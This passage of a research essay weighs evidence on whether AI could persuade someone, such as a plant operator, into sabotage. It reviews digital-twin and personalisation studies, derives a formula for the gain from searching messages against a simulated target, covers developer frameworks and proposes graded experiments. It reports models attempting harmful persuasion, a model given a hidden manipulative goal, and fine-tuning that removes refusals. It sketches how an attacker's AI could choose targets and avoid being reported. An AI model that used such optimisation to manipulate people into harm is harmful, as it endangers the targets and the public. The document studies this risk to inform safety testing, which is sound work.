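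Digital twins did much worse when researchers asked about less familiar things. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested them on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was 0.20, where 1 would mean the twins perfectly tracked who scored higher and who scored lower. On a measure of how close each answer came to the real person's, the twins scored 74.8%, compared with 73.4% for the same AI with no personal information and 62.9% for random answers.

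Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a model can come close to people's answers without distinguishing one person from another. They took predictions from four datasets, including Peng's, and subtracted the average human answer to each question, leaving only how each person differed from the average. The models explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in those differences, equivalent to correlations of about 0.13 to 0.33. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the AI.

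People are partly predictable, however. In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in how they differed from the average was stable. A perfect model of these stable differences would therefore correlate at about 0.78 with what people said on a given day. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The AI recovered only about a tenth of this part.

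The data already contained some of the information the AI missed. A standard statistical model that could also learn from other people's answers to the same question explained 15.4% of the differences in that dataset, compared with 5.3% for the AI. Giving the AI more examples didn't reliably help. Two models got worse at picking up these question-specific differences after researchers trained them further on human answers.

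### Questions the person has never answered

Park's simulations probably did better partly because they used a newer model and partly because their information was more closely related to the questions. For example, you can tell a lot about someone's views on religion from their views on abortion. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern within a single dataset, where the AI recovered far more about individuals on policy questions than on other questions.

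The economic games in Park's study are a harder test, because participants made decisions about real money, such as how much to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate with one. Neither the surveys nor the two-hour interviews about participants' lives helped the AI predict these choices. Its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everybody. Participants' own choices were fairly stable, differing by only 0.21 on average when they played again two weeks later. Park and colleagues found that the simulated people were too inclined to maximise their earnings.

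Sabotage is likely to be harder to predict from ordinary conversation than sharing money is, because a decision to break a pump has even less in common with the contents of most messages. Researchers also have no data on such decisions to check a prediction against. An AI might predict the operator's taste in music, politics and jokes almost perfectly, yet could still do little better than guess whether the operator would break the pump.

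More text would probably improve accuracy only slightly. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth was about 1,300 words, or three days of writing for an operator who writes 500 words a day. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that when models predicted personality from people's own writing, their predictions mostly stayed close to the average, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

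Unlike an interview, months of messages record how the operator responded to this friend's requests, compliments and arguments. Ahn's results suggest such a record could be valuable, because people's own earlier answers to a question recovered 58% of the stable, question-specific differences, nearly six times as much as the AI did. An AI with a long history of asking for small favours might therefore become very good at predicting how the operator will respond to the next one. But it would have no earlier answer to draw on when it first asked for sabotage. No published persuasion experiment appears to have given an AI months of someone's private messages, so nobody knows how well responses to small requests would predict the response to a harmful one.

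### Predicting which message will work

To search for the best thing to say, the friend needs to predict how the operator's mind will change, which is different from predicting what the operator thinks now. There is less research on this, and the results are worse.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested eight AI models on 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other hadn't. The models read the post with one reply at a time and judged whether that reply would change the poster's mind. They were wrong 41 to 46% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. GPT-5.5 performed best.

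This test comes close to measuring the skill a persuader needs, because the model had to tell which of two replies to the same person had worked. But it had only one post from which to learn about that person. Some of the replies that failed may have been good arguments that the poster never read. An AI that knew the poster well might do considerably better.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI persuader, then compared their answers with those of simulated listeners. An ordinary language model playing the listener was far too easy to persuade. In one conversation, its belief went from 3% to 92% when the persuader only restated its claim. A persuader that always did this ranked second out of six with one type of simulated listener and first with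 another, ahead of several leading AI models.

The team also built a more careful simulation, which tracked several connected beliefs and updated them with each argument. In this simulation, the persuader that only restated its claim came last. In a small pilot test on one topic, the team measured how well the simulations reproduced specific people's reactions. The average error was 0.143 for the careful simulation, about 0.145 for the ordinary ones, and 0.151 when another person with similar starting beliefs was the stand-in. The simulations were therefore about as accurate as such a person, and Moore and colleagues don't treat the differences as decisive.

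The weakness of ordinary simulations matters more when an AI is searching for a persuasive message than when it is making a single prediction. An AI that tests thousands of messages on a simulation with faults will tend to find the ones that exploit those faults, so it could send the operator a message that works on the simulation but sounds absurd to a person.

### Why personal information helped in some experiments

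The results of personalisation studies seem to conflict on whether giving an AI facts about the listener makes it more persuasive, but much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that knowing about a person helps to persuade them. In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with those facts had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of moving the participant towards greater agreement. That figure includes the difference between GPT-4 and a human, although many people quote it as the effect of personalisation alone. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, a difference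 too small to distinguish from chance.

The effect of the facts themselves is the ratio of the two:

1.81 / 1.22 ≈ 1.49

The facts therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. That is still substantial, but the evidence for it is much weaker (P = 0.04), and each of the four main conditions had only 150 debates. Human opponents who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, also report that personalisation works. Most of their seven sub-studies compared messages that matched a person's psychology with messages written for a different kind of person. Extraverts preferred an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts to one written for introverts. This shows that a bad match can hurt, but an advertisement written for everyone might have done as well as the matched one.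 The studies also relied mainly on how persuasive people found the messages. In one sub-study, extraverts said they would pay more for the phone after seeing the matching advertisement, but when each person saw only one version, the effect on what they would pay was not distinguishable from zero. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, likewise found that the match between a political advertisement and a person's personality predicted how persuasive that person found it.

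Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, made both comparisons in one experiment. GPT-4 wrote political messages for each participant using the right personal details, the wrong ones or none. The figures are effects on attitudes, in percentage points.

| Issue | Right details | Wrong details | No details |
|---|---|---|---|
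| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On NATO, the third column shows that GPT-4 was more persuasive when it ignored the person than when it personalised its messages. Comparing only the first two columns would misleadingly suggest that personalisation made the messages more than five times as effective. On average, the difference between using the right details and using none was too small to distinguish from chance. Using nine details instead of one didn't help either.

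The format may explain some of the remaining difference from Salvi's result. Hackenburg and Margetts tested a single written message, whereas Salvi's GPT-4 could respond to what the participant said but had to keep each turn to a sentence or two. Knowing which argument to choose may help an AI that can make only one more than an AI that can make ten. That would also fit the tiny effect of personal information in the 2025 *Science* study, where the AI could write at length, but no experiment has varied the length to test this.

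More information can also make a message worse. In their last study, Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT only each person's most distinctive trait, because in early tests it had used a fuller personality profile as a list of points to cover. Neither side considers the question settled. Hackenburg and Margetts wrote in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their results might be a lower bound on what AI could do with personal data, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still describes the evidence as mixed.

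All these experiments used a few demographic facts or personality scores. Park's demographic simulations were barely better than guessing the most common answer, so it isn't surprising that similar facts helped persuaders little. The studies are decent evidence that an AI gains little from knowing the operator's age and politics, but much weaker evidence about what it could gain from knowing the operator well.

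### How much a search could gain

A simple formula shows how the accuracy of a simulation affects the value of searching with it. Suppose the friend writes N possible messages, scores each on a simulation of the operator, and sends the one with the highest score. The gain depends on three quantities:

- **ρ** (rho) is the correlation between the simulation's scores and the messages' true effects on this operator.
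- **σ** (sigma) is the spread, or standard deviation, of those true effects.
- **m(N)** is the average value of the highest of N random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Let μ be the average true effect of the messages, and put the simulation's scores on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If scores and true effects follow a joint normal distribution, a message with score S has an expected true effect of:

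E(effect | S) = μ + ρσS

The highest of the N scores is m(N) on average. Substituting this for S gives the expected effect of the message that the friend sends, and subtracting μ leaves the gain over picking a message at random:

gain = ρ × σ × m(N)

| Messages tested | m(N) | Gain if ρ = 0.2 | Gain if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31σ | 1.23σ |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50σ | 2.01σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65σ | 2.59σ |
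| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.97σ | 3.89σ |

Testing ten messages on the better simulation gains more than testing a million on the worse one, so extra computing power is a poor substitute for understanding the operator. With 1,000 messages, doubling ρ would double the gain. Achieving the same gain by testing more messages would take over ten billion of them.

The two values of ρ roughly match the research on survey answers. Peng's digital twins had an average correlation of 0.20 with real people, and in Ahn's data people's own inconsistency limited the correlation to about 0.78. A superhuman model might approach that limit, making the gain from a search about four times as large. But those correlations are for predicting survey answers, and the Reddit results suggest that predicting the effects of messages is at least as hard.

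The formula also makes several assumptions that may fail:

- It treats the messages as independent. If the AI writes 1,000 versions of the same argument, the effective number is much smaller.
- It assumes that the simulation is as reliable about its highest-scoring messages as about ordinary ones. Moore's simulated listeners suggest otherwise, and a faulty simulation could gain less than the formula predicts, or even lose.
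- It assumes that true effects are roughly normal. If nearly every message does nothing but one in a million would transform the operator, σ could be small even though a perfect simulation would be extremely valuable. This is close to what believers in superhuman persuasion have in mind, and a correlation measured on ordinary messages can't show whether a simulation would recognise the exception.
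- It covers one choice. A friend who plans a year of conversation could gain more by combining many choices, but would also have to predict much further ahead.

### Why similar averages don't settle the question

The petition experiments found a spread of only 7.5 percentage points between the best and worst of eight approaches. Those figures are averages over many people, and what works could still differ greatly from person to person. The small spread therefore doesn't show that σ is small or that choosing the right approach matters little.

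Suppose one message moves half of operators by 20 points and has no effect on the rest, while a second message moves only the other half, also by 20 points. Each has an average effect of 10 points, so an experiment comparing their average effects would find no difference. An AI that knew which message to send to whom would move every operator by 20 points, twice the average effect of either message alone.

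To see what an ordinary experiment misses, split the effect of message i on person j into four parts:

effect = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is how much better message i works on people in general, bⱼ is how easily person j is persuaded by anything, and cᵢⱼ is how well message i suits person j. Comparing strategies by their average effect reveals only the spread of a. For a single operator, b is the same whatever the friend says, so σ depends on the spread of both a and c. In the example, a is zero for both messages, so all of σ comes from c.

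It is hard to measure c directly, because hearing one argument can change how a person responds to the next. Personalisation experiments measure only the combined effect of c and the AI's ability to predict it. If giving the AI facts about a person makes it little more persuasive, either people respond to messages in much the same way or the AI can't tell from those facts how their responses differ. Hackenburg and Margetts mention both possibilities.

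The same ambiguity affects the *Science* study, in which choosing the best of at least 12 replies at each turn added 2.3 points with open models. For 12 replies, m(N) is about 1.63. If the formula applied to whole conversations, ρ × σ would be 2.3 / 1.63, or about 1.4 points. The existing data are consistent with both a poor simulation with a wide spread (ρ = 0.2 and σ = 7 points) and a good simulation with a narrow spread (ρ = 0.8 and σ = 1.8 points). With 1,000 candidates, a perfect simulation would add about 23 points in the first case, a dramatic improvement on today's AI, but less than 6 in the second, a modest improvement.

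### When no message does much

For sabotage, the gain from simulating the operator depends on σ, the spread in how messages affect their willingness to do it. A message that makes the operator laugh, confide or donate adds nothing to that spread unless it also makes them more willing to break the pump. If no message affects that willingness, σ is zero and even a perfect simulation provides no gain.

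The next table is a rough illustration. It assumes that the operator agrees if their willingness on the day passes a threshold, and that a randomly chosen message has a one in 1,000 chance of success. The total variation in willingness, from the choice of message and everything else, has a standard deviation of 1. The friend sends the best of 1,000 messages.

| Spread of the messages' effects (σ) | Chance of success if ρ = 0.2 | Chance of success if ρ = 0.8 |
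|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 980 | 1 in 920 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 810 | 1 in 440 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 38 |

A vastly better model of the operator makes almost no difference in the top row, but makes success about ten times more likely in the bottom row. Sceptics in effect claim that the top row is right for nearly everyone, while believers in superhuman persuasion must assume something like the bottom row or an even larger effect. Nobody has measured σ for sabotage, and experiments on opinions can't measure it.

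σ probably also differs between operators. It may be close to zero for a contented operator and much larger for one who already wants revenge on the manager. An attacker who can choose among operators may therefore gain more from using a model to decide whom to ask than to decide what to say.

The friend could also use a model to decide when not to ask, since an operator who goes to the police could end the whole campaign. People presumably report suspicious contacts far more often than they commit sabotage for them, so an AI would have more examples to learn from when predicting who would report.

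## Tests that could decide the question

To settle the argument, researchers would recruit several thousand power plant operators and give half of them an AI friend for six months. They would then have either the friend or a stranger ask each operator to break a pump, and count the broken pumps. No ethics board would approve this experiment, because the people who depend on the plants haven't agreed to take part. Secretly disconnecting the pumps wouldn't solve the problem, because operators who went through with it would have to live with what they had tried to do, and the researchers would know that someone in charge of a real plant was willing to damage it.

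Undercover police sometimes let a suspect carry out what the suspect believes is a real attack. But they choose people who already seem interested, so their results are weak evidence about anyone else.

### How developers treat manipulation

Until April 2025, OpenAI tested new models for persuasion as one of the dangers in its safety framework. Recent models had reached the "medium" risk level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI then dropped the category in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria but didn't say which it fails. Severity is an obvious candidate, since the framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands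 of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators.

One broken pump falls far below that bar, but recruiting an insider could be a step in an attack that reaches it. The framework partly allows for this by listing long-range autonomy as an area for further research and defining it to include "successful social engineering attacks when needed", meaning attacks that trick people.

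OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, again lists manipulation as a risk. It sets capability levels for the other risks it covers, such as cyberattacks, but not for manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory". The framework's examples of manipulation are about elections and public opinion, not private friendships. OpenAI thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

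If a company caught someone through monitoring who was using its model to befriend operators, it would have a record researchers badly need of everyone the model had approached, including those who refused. But the company might never learn whether anyone broke a pump, and it can't monitor models that attackers run on their own computers.

OpenAI's system cards follow the 2025 list. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses the three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers whether the model deceives its own users, for example about coding work or a broken search tool. A model could be honest with its user and still be very good at manipulating a third person on that user's behalf.

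Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google also calls its threshold exploratory and argues against very costly protection for such a model's weights, because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

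The word "systematically" fits the fear that AI could persuade almost anyone. A model that persuaded only one operator in a thousand might not meet the threshold, though on the middle view that could be enough to recruit a saboteur.

In Google DeepMind's studies with human participants, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal. They told it to use manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive anyone in another. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. But the model told to manipulate was usually no better at changing what people believed or did, and people changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect.

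The results also varied by subject and country. The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health supplements, and participants in India differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. If success with investments doesn't predict success with supplements, it is unlikely to predict success in a control room. The studies left out companionship and romance, which are closest to the operator's case. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test higher-stakes situations ethically, including conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

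### Willingness to try and ability to succeed

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, tests whether models will attempt harmful persuasion at all. The researchers used 600 topics, ranging from whether cake is better than pie to whether you should abduct people for ransom. They told one model to persuade, had another play the listener, and used a third to judge whether the messages were attempts at persuasion. Because the listener was a model, they could include topics that would be unethical to test on people.

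In August 2025, even Claude 4 Opus, a relatively cautious model, tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the most harmful topics. Six months later, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, according to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro tried 35% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro almost every time, though Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to about 25% when it was set to reason for longer. All these models now have successors.

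The chance that a model asked to do harm succeeds is the product of two others:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

FAR.AI measures the first factor, while sceptics and their opponents disagree about the second. A low attempt rate is good news, but it depends on safeguards an attacker may be able to remove. After Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on harmful examples, the model almost never refused.

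In separate assessments, Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found the model more inclined to manipulate than earlier ones, but found no evidence that it was more effective at it. Kowal and colleagues object that the measured odds of changing people's beliefs had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, though the margins of error were too wide to confirm the increase. They think a real improvement is the most likely explanation. That seems fair, and even if they are wrong, a test too small to detect a doubling provides little reassurance.

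### Simulated people

Researchers can test persuasion on thousands of simulated people cheaply and without harming anyone. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, created 3,309 AI personas, each based on one respondent to the General Social Survey. A second AI then tried to make each persona's beliefs more extreme over a 30-turn conversation. These personas became more willing to give money, support violent protest and go to war for a belief than personas that had a neutral conversation. The effects were larger when the AI reinforced a belief that already mattered to the persona.

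If people behaved like this, it would support the middle view, which depends on finding those who already lean towards the act. But the beliefs that didn't matter to the personas included claims such as "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches", and pushing such beliefs also made them more willing to go to war. Few people seem likely to react that way. Some personas replied that they were a neutral AI with no feelings or money, and rewording the question about war changed the results. Seckin and colleagues say that AI agents "are not models of humans" and that their study is about the vulnerability of AI.

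Simulations built to stand in for people also have problems. *LLM Wardens* (2026), a study of AI overseers that protect people from manipulation in conversations, compared simulated targets with real ones. Any single model predicted people's behaviour badly because its decisions were too uniform. Averaging several models helped, but many differences between simulated and real targets remained. Uniformity is a particularly serious fault in research on sabotage, where the rare exceptions matter most. In the simulations, giving the manipulator a file on the target's personality and knowledge didn't help it, but simulated targets may not respond to such details as people do.

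Better simulations are possible, at least for opinions. The careful simulation by Moore and colleagues scored 81 for likeness to people, while ordinary language models scored 64. But nobody can check a simulation's predictions about sabotage against real behaviour. Researchers could instead use it to predict the result of each new human experiment in advance, and trust it only as far as those predictions prove accurate.

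### Stand-ins, exercises and records

The acts that researchers have measured in people, such as signing a petition, donating or installing an app, don't appear to harm anyone. A stand-in for sabotage has to seem harmful, but participants tend to assume that researchers wouldn't let them do real damage. The best solution may be to make the harm small but real. For example, a second volunteer who has agreed to the risk could lose £5 if the participant does what the AI asks. Caspar's obedience experiments took this approach, using mild but real shocks.

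Security exercises could test actual operators. Many employers already send staff fake phishing emails and count how many click and how many report them. An exercise could go further if operators agreed that, at some point in the next year, a stranger might contact them online and ask them to break a safety rule on a training system that controls nothing.

Operators who expect an exercise will be warier than usual, which lowers the compliance rate, but some will comply because they guess that the request is part of the exercise. The measured rate could therefore be too low or too high. Staff may also find it hard to refuse their employer's request to take part. Months of false friendship would hurt people even if no pump were at risk, so these exercises are better suited to short approaches. They would be most useful for measuring how often operators report a suspicious contact, though the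 warning would probably inflate that figure too.

Incident records avoid these problems but usually leave out the people who refused. Police who seize a scammer's computers may find messages to everyone the scammer contacted, which would supply the missing number. Researchers could also survey staff using an old method for protecting the people who answer. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. If q is the true share of people who should answer "yes", the expected share of "yes" answers is:

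y = ½ + ½q

So q = 2y − 1, and a "yes" doesn't prove that any particular person did anything. Protecting privacy this way makes the estimate less precise, with a typical error of about 1/√n for n respondents. A survey of 10,000 staff could measure the share who had received a suspicious approach to within about two percentage points. Measuring a compliance rate of one in 1,000 would require several million respondents, far more than there are operators.

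### A graded series of tests

Sabotage for an online friend differs from signing a petition in how much the operator stands to lose, how much it harms others, and how many months of contact come before it. If an experiment changed all three at once and few people complied, researchers couldn't tell which change was responsible. They could instead start with the petition and increase one factor at a time, keeping the other two at the petition's level, and then try combinations.

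| Step | Cost to the participant | Apparent harm to others | Length of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | One conversation |
| 2 | £1 of a bonus | Another volunteer loses £1 | One week |
| 3 | £20 of a bonus | Another volunteer loses £20 | One month |
| 4 | £100 of a bonus | Another volunteer loses £100 | Six months |

Volunteers who might lose money would agree to that risk beforehand. At each step, researchers would randomly assign participants to receive the request from an AI persuader, from a trained human or in a plain message. They would also use the human group to test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about acts against self-interest.

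Participants would have to know that someone might try to influence them, and researchers would exclude people who seemed likely to be harmed. Both precautions would probably make persuasion look weaker than it is. Researchers should publish the size of the effects but not the messages that produced them.

Percentage points could be misleading in such a series. Suppose the AI triples the odds of compliance at every step:

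| Comply with the plain message | Comply with the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 23 pp |
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 pp |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 pp |

The AI multiplies the odds by three in every row, although the last column makes it look as if the AI loses nearly all its influence once the request becomes serious. Sceptics predict that this multiplier will fall towards one, so researchers should measure the multiplier itself.

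Even if every participant refused, the true compliance rate could be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that none of n participants complies is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so only rates above that can be ruled out with reasonable confidence. If 300 people all refused, the true rate could still be 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 participants, all refusing. Running the six-month step with that many people would be expensive, mostly because of the participants' time.

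Every trial should also give participants an easy way to report the persuader and record whether they did so before or after the harmful request. If six of 3,000 participants complied and 150 reported the persuader, then by the earlier formula, p / (p + r), an attacker who approached similar people one at a time would succeed before being reported only about 4% of the time.

To find out how effects change with model strength, researchers would repeat the same trials with each new generation of AI. They should include one old model every time, because the public may become warier or more trusting. They should also use versions that don't refuse, or better safeguards in a new model could look like weaker persuasion. OpenAI already follows a similar rule when it tests models for the dangers it tracks. Even then, the results might understate what a model can do because, as Linch notes, practical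 and ethical limits make it hard to bring out an AI's full persuasive ability in a laboratory.

### What each position predicts

All sides should commit to their predictions before the trials begin. Three of the four points they disagree on are about people, and the graded series could test those directly. The numbers below are suggestions.

| What researchers would test | Result favouring the sceptics | Result favouring a superhuman model of one person | Result favouring the middle view |
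|---|---|---|---|
| Rising cost | The AI's multiplier falls to about 1 by the £100 step | Most people comply at the £100 step, whoever they are | The multiplier stays above 1.5, though few people comply |
| Trust and harmful requests | Six months of contact helps no more than one conversation, and trust drops after the request | Six months of contact gets most people to comply | Six months of contact gets a few more people to comply |
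| Months of personal data | The data adds almost nothing when the request is costly or harmful | The gain keeps growing with more data | The data helps the AI choose whom to ask more than what to say |
| Stronger models | They improve only on cheap, harmless requests | They gain more and more from the same personal data | They improve a little on costly requests too |
| Reports | Reporting rises at least as fast as compliance | Reports stay rare even when the AI can't choose its targets | Compliance rises faster than reporting |

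The test of personal data needs the most care. Participants would donate six months of their messages, with other people's words removed. The AI would receive the participant's whole file, one week of it, someone else's file, or no file as a control. Before each conversation, the AI would predict whether the participant would comply, do nothing or report it. If its predictions were accurate but its requests were no more successful, the result would favour the middle view.

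Some results would favour none of the positions, such as the multiplier falling to 1.2 at the £100 step, or six months of contact increasing compliance and reporting equally. The series could also support different positions on different points. For example, AI might persuade a few people to accept heavy losses themselves but almost nobody to harm someone else, which would make fraud a much bigger worry than sabotage.

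The fourth point, whether any willing person will do, is mostly about plants. Engineers could count the posts from which one person, acting alone, could cause damage that takes weeks to repair. The more such posts there are, the more dangerous the rare recruit predicted by the middle view would be. If engineers found almost none, it would matter less whether the sceptics are right about persuasion, though the count wouldn't show that they are.

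Even losing £100 is far less serious than going to prison. If the AI's influence shrank steadily as the cost rose from £1 to £100, sceptics could reasonably expect it to keep shrinking. If it stayed level, they could still argue that it would collapse at higher stakes, but they would need to explain why it hadn't begun to shrink. People who expect an AI to succeed by building a superhuman model of one person can always say that the next AI will do it, so they should name in advance a level of capability at which failure would change their minds.

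The column on harm to others is probably the best place to start. Researchers could test its first three steps with single conversations, in a few weeks and at modest cost. The results would begin to show whether AI can persuade people to knowingly harm someone else.
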